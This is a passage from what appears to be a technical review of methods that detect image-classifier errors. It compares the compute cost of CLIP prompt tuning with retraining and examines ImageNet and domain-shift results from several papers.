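CoOp compares much less favourably with a fast training recipe. Leclerc and colleagues' ResNet-50 took about a third as many GPU-hours as CoOp's 200-epoch run and was 12 points more accurate, but it learned from 80 times as many labelled images. For someone starting a new task, labels are likely to cost more than computing. Even at one cent per label, labelling a dataset the size of ImageNet would cost about $12,800, while labelling 16 images for each of 1,000 classes would cost $160. Scores computed after training, such as Rel-U,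 also need fewer labels. Dadalto and colleagues estimate that retraining or fine-tuning needs hundreds of thousands of examples, far more than Rel-U does.

Zeng and colleagues compare the efficiency of FSMisD, trained for 30 epochs on 4 images per class, with that of a method retrained for 200 epochs on 500 images per class. The 500 images per class match CIFAR-100, not ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, FSMisD would make 12,000 image passes and the retrained method 10 million, a ratio of 833. This comparison uses one of the classifiers that need the least compute to retrain, and it understates the difference in image passes on ImageNet, where the ratio is over 2,100.

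The reported figure of 87% for tuning time could mean that FSMisD cuts the time by 87% or to 87% of what it was. Based on the number of image passes, each FSMisD pass takes about 108 times as long as a pass in the retrained method if 13% of the time remains, and about 725 times as long if 87% remains. A CoOp pass on ImageNet takes three to four times as long as a ResNet-50 pass, which needs 16 times the computation of a ResNet110 pass on CIFAR, so a factor of 50 to 60 would be unsurprising. Using several crops per image could plausibly double that factor but is unlikely to multiply it by 13. The figure therefore more likely means a cut of 87%.

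### What CLIP costs before and after tuning

The efficiency comparison leaves out CLIP's pre-training. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs for 32 epochs, or 12.8 billion image passes. That is 50 times as many as 200 epochs on ImageNet. It would be unfair to count all of this compute against one user, because the model is already trained and anyone can download it. The same is true of the ready-made ImageNet classifiers, so a fair comparison would leave out their training too.

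Tuning also takes GPU memory, because sending the gradient back through the text encoder requires storing the encoder's intermediate results for all the class texts. *Tip-Adapter* (2022) reports that both of its versions need much less GPU memory than CoOp. CoOp can still fit on a consumer card. In an earlier version of the paper, *Tip-Adapter* (2021), it took 14 hours and 40 minutes on a single RTX 3090, about twice as long as on the A100.

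The class texts no longer change after tuning, so one can compute their vectors once and store them. Each new image then only has to pass through the image encoder. For ViT-B/16, that pass takes about 17.5 billion multiplications, more than four times as many as for ResNet-50 and about 70 times as many as for ResNet110.

After enough predictions, the extra computation needed for each one cancels the saving in training. A training pass takes about three times the computation of a prediction, because calculating the gradients takes about twice as much as the prediction itself. By this count, 200 epochs of ResNet-50 on ImageNet take about 3.2 billion billion multiplications. CLIP's image encoder needs 13.4 billion more multiplications per prediction than ResNet-50, so the saving is gone after about 235 million predictions. A hospital will probably never make that many, but a large photo-sharing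 service could reach that number quickly. With ResNet110 on CIFAR, the saving is gone after only about 440,000 predictions. These figures ignore the computation used for tuning and assume that the GPUs run both networks equally efficiently, which is unlikely for a network as small as ResNet110.

### Retraining again and again

Zeng and colleagues are also concerned with datasets that keep changing. A new domain, list of classes or version of the classifier can require another training run. Retraining a ResNet-50 with FMFP on an ImageNet-sized dataset every month would cost a company about $2,600 to $9,900 a year for one seed and one setting. If the company maintained separate classifiers for 20 customers, it would pay 20 times as much. Tuning FSMisD monthly with 16 images per class would take about 14 GPU-hours a year per customer at CoOp's speed and cost at most about $30.

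Most specialised datasets are much smaller than ImageNet, and retraining on them is cheap. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* also gives training times for ResNet-50 on medical images, from 5 minutes for a set of retina photographs to 3 hours for chest X-rays and for tissue slides. Training on satellite images took 15 to 90 minutes. At the H100 prices above, one run costs between 16 cents and about $18, and three seeds with sharpness-aware steps would cost at most about $110. A hospital that changes its scanner would probably spend more on having doctors label the new images and on checking the new classifier before using it than on the GPU.

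That check is necessary with prompt tuning too. FSMisD replaces a hospital's existing classifier with a tuned version of CLIP, which makes different errors. If a regulator has approved a particular classifier, the hospital may be unable to replace it, even if the tuning takes little compute. ConfidNet and the post-hoc scores avoid this problem because they don't change the existing classifier's predictions.

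Sometimes the user cannot retrain at all. A hospital that buys its classifier from a supplier may receive only the predictions and their probabilities, without the weights or the training images. MSP, entropy and the basic form of Rel-U need only the probabilities. Rel-U can also make a small change to the input image, but this requires gradients, so the hospital would have to skip that step. If the supplier returns only the name of the predicted class, the hospital cannot use even MSP. It could still compare the image with labelled examples of that class, as TrustVLM does, but this works less well by itself.

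### When the runs multiply

Cost is a more serious obstacle for researchers who want to compare methods. Zhu and colleagues' comparison took 240 training runs on CIFAR. The same number of runs on ImageNet, using ResNet-50 and 200 ordinary epochs each, would take 38,400 to 44,160 GPU-hours at Huber and colleagues' training speed. Renting the GPUs would cost about $26,000 to $99,000, and a group with four A100s would need more than a year. Any sharpness-aware runs would add to the time and cost.

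Many academic groups could run a smaller comparison. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a survey of academics' computing resources, reports that four GPUs can reproduce the training of Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, in 18 days, or 1,728 GPU-hours. On A100s, that would be enough for about ten ordinary ImageNet runs, or for three seeds each of MSP and FMFP. Repeated ImageNet runs are also normal in other areas of research. *Layerwise LQR for Geometry-Aware Optimization of Deep Networks* (2026) averages its ImageNet training curves over five seeds, training ResNet-50 for 100 epochs in each run.

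Faster recipes would make even the large comparison feasible. With Leclerc and colleagues' recipe, 240 runs would take about 640 GPU-hours, or a week on four A100s. Their software can also train eight copies of ResNet-18, a smaller network, at once on an eight-GPU machine, which suits a comparison of seeds or settings. *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (2022) used this software to train 7,540 classifiers, each on half of ImageNet's classes. Each took about 30 minutes on a V100, an older GPU, or about 3,770 GPU-hours in total. Training on all of ImageNet took around an hour per classifier but reached only about 63% accuracy.

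However, a fast recipe may not be a fair test of the retrained methods. A short run gives CRL a shorter record of right and wrong answers to learn from and may leave FMFP with less overfitting to correct.

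## Whether gains on small datasets survive at ImageNet scale

Zeng and colleagues claim that retrained methods work poorly on large datasets, but they did not test this. Other groups have trained error detectors and classifiers on ImageNet, with mixed results.

### A detector trained on ImageNet

The most discouraging results come from *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss* (Luo, Wong and colleagues, 2021). Like ConfidNet, its method freezes a classifier and trains a second network, the detector, to predict whether the classifier is correct. The paper tested two ready-made classifiers, a ViT-B/16 vision transformer with 83.90% accuracy and a ResNet-50 with 68.72%. Each detector started as a copy of one of these networks with a new output and was fine-tuned on the ImageNet training images for one epoch.

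They compared four losses. Cross-entropy treats the task as ordinary classification into "right" and "wrong". Focal loss is a version of cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the network already handles well. ConfidNet's loss is the squared difference between the detector's output and the probability that the classifier gave the correct class. The fourth is their own steep slope loss. The detector outputs a number z, which should be positive for right predictions and negative for wrong ones. The loss first squeezes z into s = z / (1 + |z|), which lies between −1 and 1, and then charges

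exp(−a·s) − exp(−a) if the prediction is right,

exp(b·s) − exp(−b) if it is wrong.

The published formula has the signs of s reversed, presumably a misprint, since it would train the detector to accept errors. For the vision transformer, a is 1 and b is 3, so the penalty is 20.0 for accepting an error with full confidence and 2.4 for flagging a correct prediction with full confidence.

The table gives the AUROC on ImageNet, in percent, averaged over three runs. No standard deviation was larger than about one point.

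| Detector | Classifier | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | ConfidNet's loss | Steep slope loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 | 51.62 | 52.38 | 60.14 | 73.68 |
| ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | 51.24 | 51.26 | 66.23 | 74.31 |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | 53.43 | 52.37 | 55.55 | 64.34 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 52.36 | 51.43 | 62.73 | 67.92 |

Cross-entropy and focal loss did little better than guessing. Steep slope loss did best in every row, but its FPR95 was still 80.48% with vision transformers in both roles.

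Luo and colleagues emphasise the share of errors each detector flags at its default threshold. With vision transformers as both classifier and detector, the detector flagged 0.02% of errors when trained with cross-entropy, 1.35% with focal loss, 0.00% with ConfidNet's loss and 38.27% with steep slope loss. Using the steep slope detector would cut the error rate among accepted predictions from 16.1% to about 11.9%, but would also flag an eighth of the correct predictions.

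These percentages depend on the threshold, however, and are a poor measure of how well a detector ranks predictions. With ConfidNet's loss, the detector flags a prediction only if its output is below one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.001 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the detector trained with this loss also flagged 0.00% of errors, yet its AUROC was 92.12%. A user with some labelled images could choose a better threshold. The low AUROCs on ImageNet are a more serious problem, because changing the threshold does not improve the ranking.

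One column of Luo and colleagues' results, the area under the precision-recall curve for finding errors, seems to be wrong. About 16.1% of the vision transformer's predictions are errors, so a random ranking would score about 16.1%, and the worst possible ranking would score 8.5%. Steep slope loss scored 10.26%, close to the worst, although its AUROC was far above the 50% expected by chance. Luo and colleagues attribute this to where the detector's scores lie relative to 0.5, but the metric depends only on the order of those scores. They more likely ranked the predictions in reverse for this column.

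### The missing MSP baseline

On small datasets, training a detector gave a modest improvement over MSP. On CIFAR-10, where the classifier's accuracy was 92.19%, MSP had an AUROC of 91.53%, compared with 92.12% for a detector trained with ConfidNet's loss and 92.22% for one trained with steep slope loss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the AUROCs were 98.63%, 98.82% and 98.83%, in the same order. The MNIST classifier made only 90 errors, so the FPR95 values of 5.56%, 3.33% and 2.22% correspond to five, three and two accepted errors.

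Luo and colleagues left MSP out of their ImageNet table. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) reports an AUROC of 86.18% and an FPR95 of 63.95% for MSP on a ResNet-50, while the best detector on Luo and colleagues' ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 74.31% and an FPR95 of 77.89%. But the first classifier is 76.13% accurate and the second only 68.72%. Luo and colleagues say they used PyTorch's standard ResNet-50, which also has 76.13% accuracy, so they may not have prepared the images as the network requires. This could have weakened MSP as well.

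It is unlikely to have weakened it by 12 points, though. In the study by Galil and colleagues, the lowest AUROC of MSP on any of the 523 ImageNet classifiers was about 77%, higher than any result in Luo and colleagues' table. Luo and colleagues' vision transformer has normal accuracy, and MSP on an ordinary ViT-B/16 should reach about 85%, compared with 73.68% for the trained detector. The detector therefore almost certainly ranks errors worse than MSP, which the classifier already provides without extra training. Steep slope loss trains this detector better than the other three losses do, but the results give no reason to use the detector.

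### Stylised, attacked and blurred images

Luo and colleagues also tested the detectors on altered versions of the ImageNet validation images, using vision transformers as both classifier and detector. They rendered the images in other styles, applied adversarial attacks, and used four kinds of blur at the highest severity. The table shows accuracy and AUROC in percent, from one run each.

| Test images | Classifier accuracy | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | ConfidNet's loss | Steep slope loss |
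|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised | 15.94 | 49.07 | 46.01 | 57.29 | 67.68 |
| Adversarial | about 6.1 | 51.28 | 52.39 | 55.81 | 65.36 |
| Defocus blur | 31.83 | 50.13 | 51.28 | 54.27 | 64.34 |
| Glass blur | 28.76 | 50.31 | 56.57 | 58.78 | 70.18 |
| Motion blur | 43.24 | 50.76 | 54.02 | 58.36 | 69.52 |
| Zoom blur | 39.68 | 54.90 | 57.19 | 62.47 | 70.94 |

The ranking of the loss functions hardly changes, and steep slope loss scores 3 to 9 points lower than on the original images. The drop is smaller than one might expect, but the detector would not make the classifier usable. On the stylised images, at the default threshold, the detector accepts about 11,400 of the 50,000 predictions, and 69% of those are wrong.

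### Why a trained detector might fail

Luo and colleagues blame the shortage of errors. A good classifier gets most of its training images right, so a detector can achieve a low loss by accepting every prediction. They tried giving the rarer misclassified images more weight in the loss. This improved cross-entropy and focal loss on most metrics, but both still had a lower AUROC than steep slope loss. Adding the weights to steep slope loss brought no overall gain.

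Reweighting gives each error more weight but adds no new errors. Comparing classifiers that make different numbers of errors is a rough test of whether a shortage of errors limits detection. The ResNet-50 got 31.3% of the validation images wrong and the vision transformer 16.1%. A vision transformer detector trained with ConfidNet's loss scored six points higher when the classifier was the ResNet-50, but one trained with cross-entropy scored no higher. On CIFAR-10 the classifier got only 7.8% of the test images wrong, and detection worked well. A shortage of errors may therefore contribute, but it can't explain why ImageNet is so much harder.

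ImageNet also has many classes that look almost the same. *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022) sorted 253 ImageNet classes into ten broad groups, such as birds and cars. One ResNet-18 chose the right group for 96.52% of images, and a second chose the right class for 71.18%. If the second network confuses groups about as often as the first, roughly seven out of eight of its errors stay within a group. To catch these errors, a detector has to notice, for example, that a bird has been labeled as the wrong species. The experiment did not measure whether such errors are harder to detect. Out-of-distribution detectors tend to get worse as the number of known classes grows, but this is only an analogy, because they look for unfamiliar images rather than errors on familiar ones.

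Ambiguous labels are another likely cause. ImageNet gives each image one label even if it shows several objects, and some labels are wrong. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, note that the best classifiers exceed 95% accuracy with improved labels. Suppose a classifier is 88% accurate by the original labels and 95% accurate by the improved ones. Then at least 7 of every 12 predictions counted as errors under the original labels are right.

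Such false errors limit the AUROC that any score can reach. If a share m of the recorded errors are really right answers, and they score like other right answers, then

measured AUROC = (1 − m) × true AUROC + m × 50%.

If the true AUROC is 93%, typical of MSP on CIFAR-10, m = 19% is enough to lower the measured AUROC to 85%, the median for MSP on ImageNet. Ambiguous labels could in principle account for the whole difference between the two datasets. Testing this would require recomputing AUROC with the improved labels, which none of these papers did.

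Higher resolution seems the least likely cause of the decline. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with the wide residual network, MSP's AUROC fell from 93.24% on CIFAR-10 to 87.75% on CIFAR-100, although both datasets have images of the same size. The ResNet-50 above still reached 86.18% on ImageNet, where images have 49 times as many pixels. Most of the decline therefore comes with the move from 10 classes to 100, though the comparison is only suggestive because it mixes networks and training recipes.

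Similar classes, ambiguous labels and high resolution may explain why error detection is harder on ImageNet, but they affect MSP too, so they do not explain why a trained detector falls more than ten points behind it. The experiment's design is a more likely cause. The detector was trained for only one epoch, at a very low learning rate. Luo and colleagues describe the result as overfitting, but an AUROC near 50% after one epoch looks at least as much like underfitting. On CIFAR-10 they started from the models published with ConfidNet, which may already have included a trained detector, so they did not treat the two datasets the same way.

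The detector also receives only the image, not the classifier's prediction. ViLU, which predicts CLIP's errors, had the same weakness when given only the image, but it clearly outperformed MSP on ImageNet once it also received the class CLIP had predicted. So a trained detector can work at this scale if it has the right inputs and enough errors to learn from. ConfidNet's own design is unreliable even on smaller datasets. In the comparison by Jaeger and colleagues, its rank among the scores varied from third to twelfth across datasets.

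### A training method whose gain carries over

"Typicalness-Aware Learning" (TAL) changes how the classifier itself is trained, and its gain on ImageNet is about as large as on CIFAR-100. It is based on the idea that standard training makes classifiers overconfident by forcing them to fit atypical images, whose labels describe them poorly. The classifier's raw outputs for an image form a vector with a length and a direction. Ordinary training can reduce the loss by lengthening this vector, which raises confidence without changing the ranking of the classes. TAL fixes the length at a value T, so the classifier learns only the direction.

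The value of T depends on how typical the image is. TAL keeps the mean and variance of the features of the last 20,000 training images that the classifier got right. An image whose features are close to any of these counts as typical and gets a T near 10. The least typical images get a T near 100. Suppose the correct class leads its only serious rival by 0.05 in the direction of the arrow. Counting only those two classes, the correct one has a probability of 62% at T = 10 and 99.3% at T = 100. So training keeps pushing a typical image towards its label but soon has little effect on an atypical one. The full loss also includes ordinary cross-entropy, which gets more weight for atypical images. At test time, the confidence score depends only on the direction.

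The table compares MSP on an ordinary classifier with TAL.

| Dataset and network | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, TAL | AURC, MSP | AURC, TAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 84.07 | 85.36 | 99.83 | 90.60 |
| CIFAR-100, WRNet | 87.47 | 88.41 | 57.60 | 55.41 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 85.75 | 86.51 | 79.06 | 73.28 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 86.18 | 87.11 | 72.73 | 64.66 |

TAL raised AUROC by 0.93 points on ImageNet and by 0.76 to 1.29 points on CIFAR-100. AURC fell by 11% on ImageNet, more than with any CIFAR-100 network. Accuracy rose only from 76.13% to 76.43%, which explains about a tenth of the fall in AURC, and better ranking explains the rest. FPR95 worsened slightly, from 63.95% to 64.93%. TAL therefore seems to remove very confident errors, which affect AURC most, without helping with errors in the middle of the ranking.

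The improvement comes from the training and not just from the new score. A cosine score that ignores the vector's length had an AUROC of only 79.49% on the ordinary ResNet-50. On CIFAR-100, the same score was within about a point of MSP on all three networks, so testing only on small images would not have revealed how badly it does on ImageNet.

The ImageNet result comes from one network, with no reported spread across repeated runs. The baseline's accuracy of 76.13% is exactly that of PyTorch's ready-made ResNet-50, so the baseline may be a downloaded classifier with a different training recipe. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* gives a reduction in AURC of 3.7 in its text, which doesn't match the 8.07 in its table. There is probably a real gain of about one point, but another group should repeat the experiment.

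### Label smoothing does the same harm on ImageNet

Label smoothing harmed error detection in Zhu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, tested whether this also happens on ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer from scratch, without smoothing and at three smoothing strengths, and kept everything else the same. Label smoothing sometimes improved accuracy, but it made error detection worse for both networks, and more so at greater strengths. If a user allowed only 1% errors among accepted predictions, the classifiers trained with smoothing could accept almost no predictions. A DenseNet on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern.

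Their explanation concerns the top raw output, the largest logit. Compared with ordinary training, label smoothing adds a gradient that pushes this output down with a strength of

α (1 − P − 1/K),

where α is the amount of smoothing, P is the chance that the prediction is wrong and K is the number of classes. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the push is 0.095 for a prediction with a 5% chance of being wrong and 0.040 for one with a 60% chance. Label smoothing thus lowers the confidence of good predictions more than that of bad ones, and their scores overlap more.

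Smoothing did more damage when Xia and colleagues mixed in sketches of the ImageNet classes. Among its 9,088 most confident predictions on the combined set (10% of the total), the ResNet-50 made 168 errors without smoothing, 470 with α = 0.1 and 905 with α = 0.3. The vision transformer made 125, 260 and 548.

Normalising the logits after training, as Cattelan and Silva proposed, brought the classifiers trained with label smoothing close to the ordinary ones, which it hardly changed. Xia and colleagues suggest that label smoothing may partly explain why many accurate ready-made classifiers rank their errors badly.

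This is the cleanest evidence that a result from CIFAR can hold on ImageNet, because only the label smoothing varied. The result shows that smoothing harms error detection rather than that a method improves it, but someone who is training an ImageNet classifier anyway can get better detection by leaving smoothing out, with no extra computation.

### Classifiers that learn to abstain

Another group of methods trains the classifier to abstain. SelectiveNet adds a separate output for accepting or rejecting each prediction, and Deep Gamblers adds an abstention class. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) also uses an abstention class, and mixes the classifier's own predictions into its training targets. On CIFAR-10, when 90% of predictions are accepted, its error rate on those predictions is 1.93%, compared with 2.89% for MSP.

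Much of this difference comes from the classifier. Over all predictions, the error rate is 6.05% with Self-Adaptive Training and 6.79% with the ordinary classifier. Flagging the least confident 10% catches 4.3 errors per 100 predictions with Self-Adaptive Training and 4.2 with the ordinary classifier. *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022) likewise argues that methods like Self-Adaptive Training do well because they train a better classifier, not because of their abstention mechanisms.

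The advantage seems to disappear on ImageNet. *Selective classification using a robust meta-learning approach* (2022) compares the three methods with its own method, which learns a confidence score using a second set of labelled images. The table shows the percentage of accepted predictions that are correct.

| Coverage | Self-Adaptive Training | Deep Gamblers | SelectiveNet | Meta-learning method |
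|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 95.34 | 95.27 | 95.19 | 96.22 |
| 50% | 90.12 | 90.53 | 90.22 | 91.67 |
| 60% | 87.16 | 87.27 | 87.74 | 87.64 |
| 80% | 82.12 | 82.06 | 81.78 | 83.38 |
| 100% | 75.31 | 75.44 | 75.02 | 75.21 |

This table has no MSP row either, but joining its points with straight lines gives an estimate of AURC. Even without the first 40% of coverage, the area is about 91 to 92 thousandths for the three older methods and 87 for the meta-learning method. In the TAL experiments, MSP on a ResNet-50 has a total AURC of 72.73 thousandths, and that classifier is only 0.7 to 1.1 points more accurate than those in the table. All four methods therefore probably rank errors worse than MSP would on a similar classifier. The comparison is rough because the table gives only five points and the training recipes may differ. The meta-learning method's lead over the others may also be overstated,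 because its score was trained on the 50,000 validation images, which most papers use for testing.

### Retraining with help from a pre-trained model

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Sample Difficulty from Pre-trained Models for Reliable Prediction*, use a pre-trained model, CLIP, to guide retraining. They measure each training image's difficulty by comparing the distance of its CLIP vector from its class average with its distance from the average of all images. They then add a loss term that rewards the classifier for spreading its probability over several classes, with more weight for harder images. CLIP processes the training images only before training starts, so the method adds little computation to the run itself.

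On ImageNet this raised a ResNet-34's accuracy by 0.55 points, and Cui and colleagues report that it also improved selective classification. CLIP's measure seems to identify hard images well. An ordinary ResNet-34 misclassified close to 90% of the 500 validation images that the measure rated most difficult. Computing the measure requires the correct label, however, so it can't be used directly to detect errors on new, unlabeled images.

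None of these ImageNet experiments includes CRL, FMFP or OpenMix, the methods that Zeng and colleagues mainly criticise. FMFP is the most likely of the three to keep its gain at this scale. It beat TAL by 1.09 to 1.79 points of AUROC on the three CIFAR-100 networks, and a ready-made vision transformer trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, one of FMFP's two parts, already ranks its ImageNet errors well. Training a ResNet-50 with and without FMFP, using three seeds each, would test whether its gain survives too. At the speeds and prices above, this would cost roughly $1,000 to $3,700.

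## Whether detectors hold up under domain shift

Testing a finished classifier on scans from a new hospital requires labels for those scans, but not retraining. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless attribute the lack of tests under domain shift to the burden of retraining. Jaeger and colleagues had run such tests on finished classifiers three years earlier. Some of the specially trained detectors they tested failed under shift, but several failed even without shift on datasets harder than CIFAR-10.

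### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark called FD-Shifts to compare confidence scores from research fields whose methods had rarely been tested against each other. They used AURC throughout because some of the methods change the classifier as well as the score.

Jaeger and colleagues compared 12 scores on small convolutional networks. Eight need only the classifier's outputs: MSP, the largest logit, entropy, and five scores computed from 50 passes with Monte Carlo dropout. The other four require special training. They are ConfidNet's score, a confidence output that DeVries and Taylor proposed in 2018, the Deep Gamblers abstention score, and a score based on the softmax probabilities of a classifier trained with Deep Gamblers. Jaeger and colleagues then tested the eight output scores on a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet, and added the Mahalanobis distance,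 which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. The benchmark does not include CRL, FMFP or OpenMix.

Three of the six datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers), are small and low-resolution. The others are BREEDS, which merges ImageNet classes into broad groups; Camelyon, which contains tissue slides for cancer detection; and iWildCam, which contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras and has classes that differ greatly in size.

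Jaeger and colleagues distinguish corruptions, sub-class shifts and new-class shifts. For a classifier that tells apes from bears, a blurred photograph of an ape is a corruption, and an ape of a kind missing from the training images is a sub-class shift. Images from a new hospital or camera also count as sub-class shifts. A meerkat is a new-class shift, because neither label is correct. To test corruptions, they applied 15 kinds of damage at five intensities to the CIFAR test images. To test sub-class shift on CIFAR-100, they trained classifiers to predict its broad groups of classes and left one class from each group out of the training data.

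### A reversal without any shift

The table gives AURC in thousandths on ordinary test images, for the convolutional networks. Lower is better.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | BREEDS | iWildCam | Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 5.62 | 4.85 | 70.2 | 8.19 | 62.3 | 10.1 |
| MSP averaged over dropout | 5.23 | 4.75 | 67.0 | 7.79 | 52.6 | 6.93 |
| ConfidNet | 5.32 | 4.81 | 72.7 | 8.30 | 143 | 5.04 |
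| Deep Gamblers, abstention score | 5.39 | 5.68 | 89.8 | 11.0 | 101 | 4.08 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 5.22 | 7.27 | 91.3 | 9.71 | 95.8 | 33.8 |

All three specially trained scores beat plain MSP on CIFAR-10 but lose to it on CIFAR-100, BREEDS and iWildCam. ConfidNet's AURC on iWildCam is more than twice that of MSP. A researcher who tested only on CIFAR-10 would therefore recommend the wrong score for the wildlife cameras in iWildCam, even if the cameras never changed.

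The leads on CIFAR-10 are also tiny. ConfidNet's advantage of 0.30 thousandths, on 9,000 test images, is smaller than the effect of moving one error from the edge of the top hundredth of the ranking to the middle of the ranking. The figures are averages over five runs, so they are steadier than that comparison suggests, but the differences on iWildCam are far larger.

Camelyon is the exception, since ConfidNet halves the AURC of MSP there and the abstention score of Deep Gamblers does even better. Camelyon has only two classes, so MSP and entropy give identical results, and a second network that uses image features has more room to help. Large images and a medical subject evidently don't prevent a trained detector from working well, although the method of DeVries and Taylor does three times worse than MSP on the same slides.

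### What changes when the images change

The next table shows four of the datasets after a shift. The iWildCam images come from other cameras and the Camelyon slides from another hospital. The CIFAR-10 column averages over the five corruption intensities, and the CIFAR-100 column uses the classes left out of training.

| Score | iWildCam | Camelyon | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, new sub-classes |
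|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 69.5 | 143 | 93.0 | 230 |
| MSP averaged over dropout | 65.9 | 151 | 81.4 | 217 |
| ConfidNet | 144 | 132 | 88.8 | 232 |
| Deep Gamblers, abstention score | 88.8 | 218 | 88.8 | 376 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 100 | 282 | 97.5 | 241 |

Results on Camelyon suggest that a detector's performance without domain shift may be a poor guide to its performance under shift. On slides from the hospitals used in training, the abstention score of Deep Gamblers had the lowest AURC of all. On slides from a new hospital, its AURC was 53 times as high and clearly worse than that of MSP. ConfidNet still beat MSP on those slides, but its lead shrank from 50% to 8%. Jaeger and colleagues ran this experiment ten times instead of five because the results varied widely between runs.

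On iWildCam, by contrast, ConfidNet was already bad before the shift and is equally bad on images from new cameras. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ConfidNet and Deep Gamblers keep their small lead over MSP. The effect of domain shift on trained detectors therefore varies, and results on blurred images are a poor guide to how a detector will perform at a new hospital.

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats a softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. This is fair, but their baseline is a choice between two scores, plain MSP and MSP averaged over dropout passes. Someone who has to choose before seeing the shifted images can't know which will do better, and with the vision transformer the wrong choice makes detection much worse.

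| Test images | Convolutional network, MSP | Transformer, MSP | Transformer, MSP averaged over dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon, familiar hospitals | 10.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Camelyon, new hospital | 143 | 62.5 | 304 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 9.77 | 18.2 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 1.89 | 1.54 |
| BREEDS, new sub-classes | 175 | 105 | 108 |
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 86.1 | 113 |
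| iWildCam, other cameras | 69.5 | 70.6 | 145 |

Dropout lowers the transformer's AURC on ordinary images from every dataset except iWildCam, but raises it on all the shifted images in the table. On images from the new hospital, dropout raises AURC from 62.5 to 304, which a classifier that is wrong 30% of the time would get with random scores.

The best argument for Zeng and colleagues' general approach is in the same table. A pre-trained transformer with plain MSP handles most shifts far better than a small network trained from scratch, and its AURC on corrupted CIFAR-10 images is lower by a factor of almost ten. But the transformer is also much larger, so the improvement can't all be attributed to pre-training. The comparison on BREEDS is also confounded because BREEDS consists of ImageNet images, and sub-classes that are new to the convolutional network may have been in the transformer's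 ImageNet pre-training data.

Detectors designed for unknown classes don't solve the problem either. With the transformer, the Mahalanobis distance does best when a house-number classifier is given CIFAR images. But it does worse than MSP at the new hospital, where its AURC is 95.1 against 62.5 (lower is better), and on the new CIFAR-100 sub-classes, where it is 158 against 70.0.

### FSMisD on altered versions of ImageNet

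Zeng and colleagues tested FSMisD on four datasets related to ImageNet. ImageNet-R contains artistic renderings such as cartoons, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that are hard for classifiers. ImageNet-O is meant to test how models respond to classes outside the usual 1,000. The table compares CoOp and FSMisD with 16 images per class. Zeng and colleagues don't tabulate accuracy on these sets, so the second column gives the accuracy that CoOp's AURC and E-AURC imply. All figures are percentages.

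| Test set | CoOp's accuracy | AUROC, CoOp | AUROC, FSMisD | FPR95, CoOp | FPR95, FSMisD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 71 | 82.83 | 83.07 | 69.44 | 67.65 |
| ImageNet-R | 76 | 88.27 | 88.41 | 57.80 | 56.34 |
| ImageNet-A | 51 | 77.21 | 77.38 | 75.65 | 74.38 |
| ImageNet-O | 42 | 76.21 | 76.21 | 78.39 | 72.39 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 71 | 82.88 | 84.03 | 68.38 | 67.67 |

FSMisD's lead in AUROC is 0.14 points on ImageNet-R and 0.17 on ImageNet-A, slightly smaller than on ImageNet. On ImageNet-R, CoOp has a higher area under the precision-recall curve for errors (70.50% against FSMisD's 70.16%), although Zeng and colleagues describe notable improvements on all metrics on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. With four images per class, LoCoOp also has a marginally lower AURC than FSMisD on ImageNet-R. Overall, FSMisD seems to keep its small advantage under these shifts.

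The comparison includes only CLIP-based methods, as it did on ImageNet itself, so it can't show that prompt tuning holds up better under domain shift than the methods it is supposed to replace.

#### The Sketch results

The ImageNet-Sketch results are hard to interpret, because they are almost the same as the ImageNet results.

| Method and images per class | AURC, ImageNet | AURC, Sketch | Reported accuracy, ImageNet | Implied accuracy, Sketch |
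|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 207.12 | 188.39 | 66.72 | 60.4 |
| CoOp, 4 | 115.93 | 115.31 | 69.72 | 69.8 |
| CoOp, 16 | 104.04 | 104.57 | 71.44 | 71.3 |
| LoCoOp, 4 | 123.56 | 124.47 | 69.49 | 69.5 |
| LoCoOp, 16 | 109.73 | 109.81 | 71.02 | 71.0 |
| FSMisD, 4 | 112.61 | 113.47 | 70.09 | 70.0 |
| FSMisD, 16 | 100.56 | 100.89 | 72.01 | 71.9 |

In all six rows for tuned prompts, AURC differs by less than 0.001 between the two datasets, and the implied accuracy on sketches is within 0.15 points of the reported accuracy on photographs. That would be remarkable, since the prompts were tuned only on photographs. Zero-shot CLIP, whose prompts were tuned on neither dataset, is about six points less accurate on sketches than on photographs. If these figures are correct, tuning on 16 photographs per class raised CoOp's accuracy by 11 points on sketches but by less than 5 on photographs.

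In the FSMisD row, the AUROC for 16 images per class also conflicts with the figures beside it. It is 0.96 points higher on sketches than on photographs, although E-AURC and implied accuracy are practically unchanged. Zeng and colleagues emphasise a 1.15-point lead over CoOp that comes from this AUROC. With four images per class, the lead is 0.24 points.

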